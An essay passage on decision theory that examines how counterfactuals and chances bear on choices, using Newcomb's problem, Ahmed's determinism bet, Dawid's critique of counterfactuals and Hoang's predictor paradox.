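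Conditional chances don't resolve Newcomb's problem, because they change over time. Just before the agent chooses, the chance that the opaque box is full is 1 or 0 whatever she does, which favours taking both boxes. Before the predictor made the forecast, the chance of a full box given one-boxing may have been 99%. Hájek's "shortly before" suggests using the chances just before the choice, but he lets the time vary somewhat with context.

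Some philosophers hold that there are basic facts about how every untossed coin would have landed. Hájek argues against this view in *Contra counterfactism*. A decision-maker can ignore this dispute, since she couldn't discover such facts before choosing and would have to rely on the chances anyway.

### Deciding without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that decisions don't need claims about what would have happened to the same person under another treatment. He contrasted "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" with "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Answering the first question requires two forecasts of how long the headache will last, one with aspirin and one without. Trials on similar people can test both forecasts, and the patient can then choose the option with the better expected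 result. The second question compares what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin, which nobody can observe.

Dawid objected in particular to what he called fatalism, the assumption that each patient's response to every treatment is already fixed and an experiment only reveals it. As the hospital's trial showed, analysts who assume how a patient's responses to two treatments are related may reach conclusions that depend on an untestable guess.

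In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) make the guess explicit. They treat the real and imagined worlds as two parts of one probability model and let the analyst choose how much information the worlds share. In their running example, students may attend a revision class before an exam. Suppose a trial shows that 60% pass with the class and 30% without it, and that one student stayed away and failed. If the two worlds are independent, the probability that she would have passed if made to attend is 60%. If she brings the same ability and luck to both worlds, and the class never causes anyone to fail, the probability is 43%, because 30% of students pass only with the class, and they come from the 70% who fail without it. The trial results are consistent with both answers, but a school deciding whether to run the class next year needs only the two pass rates.

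Dawid's approach therefore works very well for choosing a policy for future cases, but it helps a court less. If the student sues the school for cancelling the class, the judge has to ask what would have happened to her had it gone ahead. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to such questions, but warned that the answer may remain ambiguous however much data there is. The ambiguity is sometimes tiny. Suppose a poison kills 90% of the people who swallow it, while only 0.1% of similar people would die that day without it. The probability that a victim would have lived without the poison is then at least 99.8% by the formula for bounds given earlier, whatever we assume about how the worlds with and without the poison are related.

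Learning from a single case falls between these examples. If a patient doesn't respond to one drug, her doctor may wonder whether she would have responded to another. While she can still take the other drug, the doctor's answer is a forecast, and researchers can test it by giving that drug to people for whom the first one failed. If she has died, nobody can test it on her. A government that wants to know whether negotiation would have prevented a war faces a harder problem, because it has no group of similar wars to sample. Dawid could answer that the lesson matters only if it improves later forecasts. That seems right for choosing what to do, but not for assigning blame. Armstrong's test for forecasting models also relies on altered histories that nobody can observe.

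Two possible experiments support opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. A researcher could wait until the predictor has made its forecasts, then toss a coin to decide which boxes each player takes. Players who took both boxes would win $1,000 more on average. Or, before the predictor examined the players, she could train some of them to prefer one box, and those players would win far more than the others. Both experiments compare only observable outcomes. Dawid's demand for testable forecasts can't settle which choice is right, because the player still has to decide which experiment her choice resembles.

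### Betting on the past

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that if determinism is true, a different choice now would require either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. This is a problem for causal decision theory because an agent can't cause a change in either. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that she therefore seems to have reason to hold the laws and the past fixed. But together they determine what she does, so she has no alternatives to consider.

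Arif Ahmed turns this into a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to choose in the sense that matters for decision theory. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
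|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she takes Bet 1, nothing in the past determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should obviously take Bet 2.

CDT recommends Bet 1. On the standard account, which comes from Lewis, we imagine a different choice by keeping the past as it was until shortly before and then allowing a small miracle, such as the firing of one extra neuron. The state of the world in 10 million BC is therefore the same whichever bet she imagines taking. If p is her probability for P, the bets are worth:

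- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of p. Two-boxers defend similar reasoning in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor in that problem can make a mistake, so a player might find $1,001,000. Suzie can't win the $10, because to win it she would have to take Bet 1 in a world whose past and laws made her take Bet 2.

The example works only if the agent is very confident in determinism. If determinism is false, P is false too, since nothing in the distant past settled her choice. Suppose her probability for determinism is d, and her choice gives her no evidence about it. If she takes Bet 1, she loses $1 whether or not determinism is true. Bet 2 is worth d × $1 − (1 − d) × $10 under evidential decision theory (EDT), which is better only if d is above 9/11, or about 82%. Anyone who shares Hájek's view that physics points towards chance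 should therefore take Bet 1 even under EDT. That makes the bet less of a practical worry, but CDT's advice to someone who is sure of determinism still looks wrong.

James Joyce, in a 2016 review of a book by Ahmed, denied that such an agent faces a real decision. He argued that if she thinks the past leaves only one bet open to her, she can't also treat both bets as options, and CDT advises only people who have options. This protects CDT, but the same argument applies to every decision made by someone convinced of determinism. She thinks the past leaves only one act open whenever she chooses anything, even lunch, and she still has to choose. Joyce therefore needs to explain why she may ignore determinism when choosing lunch but not when Billy offers her the bet.

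Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that people who take determinism seriously still face choices. They keep CDT's use of counterfactuals but treat only some of them as relevant to a decision. Bet 1's payoff if P were true is irrelevant, because P rules out Bet 1. Once Suzie leaves out the impossible combinations, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

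Their answer gives the right result here, but that depends on how detailed the states are. In a deterministic world, a complete description of the past is compatible with only one act. If Suzie used complete descriptions and, for each act, rescaled her probabilities over those that allowed it, she would be conditioning on the act, as EDT does, and would take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who wants to avoid this needs a reason for using less detailed states.

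A person could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Suzie would then reason that P would be true if she took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1, and would choose correctly. But if the whole past may vary with the choice, the forecast in Newcomb's problem may vary too, and CDT loses its reason for taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists want to take both boxes and to answer "yes" when asked whether a deterministic theory they firmly believe is true. Adam Elga proved that no theory that scores acts by supposing them can guarantee both. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies by treating the laws as predictors of the choice and letting CDT's advice depend on what the agent expects to do, as it does in Death in Damascus. That dependence wouldn't help in Ahmed's bet as he describes it, since p has no effect on the $9 difference.

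In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2022) thinks causation shouldn't matter to decisions at all. He recommends choosing the act that would have the best outcome, whether or not it would cause that outcome, and gives three kinds of case where what an act causes differs from what depends on it. An act may cause a good result that would have happened anyway, as when a bystander and a lifeguard both throw ropes to a swimmer and either rope would have been enough. An act may also constitute a good result instead of causing it, as when phoning a friend keeps a promise to call. Finally, under determinism, the past or the laws of nature would have been different if the agent had acted differently, although she couldn't have caused the difference.

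Hedden's theory is attractive in the case of the ropes. A bystander who knows that the lifeguard will save the swimmer gains nothing by throwing a second rope, even if it would help to pull the swimmer in. But Ahmed makes nearly the same point within CDT. An assassin whose equally skilled backup will shoot if he doesn't should treat the victim's death as fixed when he decides, even though his own shot would cause it. Gallow adds that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and scarcely mentioned causation, so Hedden's disagreement may only be with the theory's name. In Suzie's case, Hedden's rule recommends Bet 2 if the past would have been different and Bet 1 if a law would have been different, so it can't replace an account of which to hold fixed.

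### Counterfactuals as the agent's own invention

Perhaps nothing in the world determines what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* suggests how this could be so. A video game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and its player can ask what it would return for any button. An agent that is part of the world has no such function, because its act is one more fact about the world, and the world contains only the act it takes. To compare acts, the agent must build the alternatives itself by choosing which facts to change and which to keep.

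Demski separates two uses of counterfactuals that this picture can confuse. He thinks counterfactuals in ordinary language are usually conditional probabilities from another standpoint, often our own at an earlier time. For example, "If it had rained, we would not have come" means that this morning, before we knew we were coming, we would have expected not to come if it rained. When an earlier standpoint doesn't work, we imagine a reasonable outsider who lacks some of our knowledge. The second use is in decisions, where counterfactuals are the estimates an agent uses to choose. The agent needs these estimates even for acts it already knows it won't take. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because its estimate for one of those acts is absurd.

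This distinction limits how far Hájek's argument undermines counterfactual reasoning, because the argument is about whether statements are true. An estimate that crossing a bridge is worth 9.8 doesn't state which outcome would occur, so it can be useful even if every plain "would" statement about the bridge is false. The distinction also changes how to judge a counterfactual. A linguist can ask whether an analysis fits what speakers mean, while a designer asks whether agents that use a certain kind of estimate choose well.

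Even if an agent builds the alternatives itself, evidence constrains them, as it constrains subjective degrees of belief. Demski thinks that decision counterfactuals should match the conditional expectations of EDT almost all the time, and an agent can check its estimate for any act by taking it. The agent still has some freedom in what it assumes about acts it never takes and about what else would vary with its choice. In Newcomb's problem, those assumptions can change its winnings by nearly a million dollars. Comparing the winnings of agents that use different estimates won't persuade two-boxers, who don't accept winnings as the measure in that problem.

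*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang 2020) claims to prove that no agent can guarantee a choice that is best by its own counterfactuals. Hoang divides an agent called Alice into Emma, who forms beliefs by the rules of probability, and Dan, who makes decisions. Emma prefers an act if her expected reward given that act is at least as high as given any other. Hoang calls this a counterfactual preference, although it uses ordinary conditional expectations, as EDT does.

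Dan must choose one of n closed boxes. Emma is certain that a predictor knows her data and her initial beliefs, and so can work out how likely she thinks Dan is to choose each box. The predictor puts a prize in the first box to which Emma gives a probability of at most 1/n. There must be such a box, since the probabilities add up to 1. With four boxes and probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the prize goes in the third box. Emma knows this, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that Dan will choose another box. In general, she thinks the probability that Dan will miss the prize is at least 1 − 1/n.

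Dan can't escape by asking Emma where the prize is. If she expected him to follow her advice, she would give the third box a high probability and the prize would be in a different one. Hoang's proof depends on three assumptions:

- Emma never becomes certain of what Dan will do. If she did, her expectations for the other boxes would be undefined.
- She is certain, or nearly certain, that the predictor can reconstruct her beliefs.
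- The reward can depend on how likely she thinks each choice is, and not only on the choice.

AIXI, the ideal learning agent that treats itself as outside its environment, avoids the result because its framework excludes the third assumption. Most everyday decisions avoid it too. For example, a bus doesn't slow down because a commuter expects to catch it. Hoang's heading, "Counterfactual optimization is impossible", is too strong, since he proves only that an agent can't always achieve it and says that a good decision procedure should achieve it often. The theorem also doesn't show that Emma's counterfactuals are wrong. She knows exactly where the prize is, but its location depends on her forecast of Dan, much as Death's location depends on the man's choice of city.

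In Hoang's analysis of Newcomb's problem, the right choice can depend on how much more Alice thinks the predictor knows about her than she does. In his version, the predictor estimates the probability that she will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. If Alice thinks the predictor knows no more about her than she does, her choice tells her nothing new about the contents, and she should take both boxes. Suppose instead that she thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, and expects the predictor's extra data to move the probability of one-boxing to either 60% or 40%. The opaque box then has a 52% chance of being full if she takes only that box and a 48% chance if she takes both. With the usual $1,000,000 at stake, that difference is worth $40,000, far more than the extra $1,000 from taking both. If the data moved the probability by only one point either way,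 the difference would be worth $400, and she should take both. A follower of CDT would reject these calculations, as she rejects EDT's.

### Conditions for relying on a counterfactual

Most of the critics would let the commuter compare the bus with the bicycle. Hájek would want her to use chances, and Dawid would want forecasts she could test by making each trip on several mornings. Ahmed's objection doesn't arise, because neither journey time depends on whether the distant past determined her choice. Hoang's doesn't arise either, because the traffic doesn't respond to her beliefs about herself.

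Repeated trials are the most widely acceptable support for a counterfactual claim, provided they resemble the decision. Trials that assign people's actions by coin flip are good evidence about a drug, but anyone who relies on them in Newcomb's problem has already assumed the answer that one-boxers reject. When nobody can repeat the event, a well-understood mechanism can support the claim instead. A pathologist who knows how a poison stops the heart, and finds nothing else wrong with the victim, has good reason to say that he would have lived without it.

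When neither trials nor mechanisms give a single answer, it helps if the models support the same choice, even if they disagree about other things. Suppose the school will compensate the student who failed if the class would have given her more than a 40% chance of passing. That chance is between 43% and 86% under every model that fits the trial, so the school should pay without settling how much the real and imagined worlds share. If the threshold were 50%, the models would disagree about whether to pay, and a larger trial of the same kind could not settle it. Models that agree could also all be wrong if they share a false assumption, such as that the exam in the trial was as hard as the one she sat.
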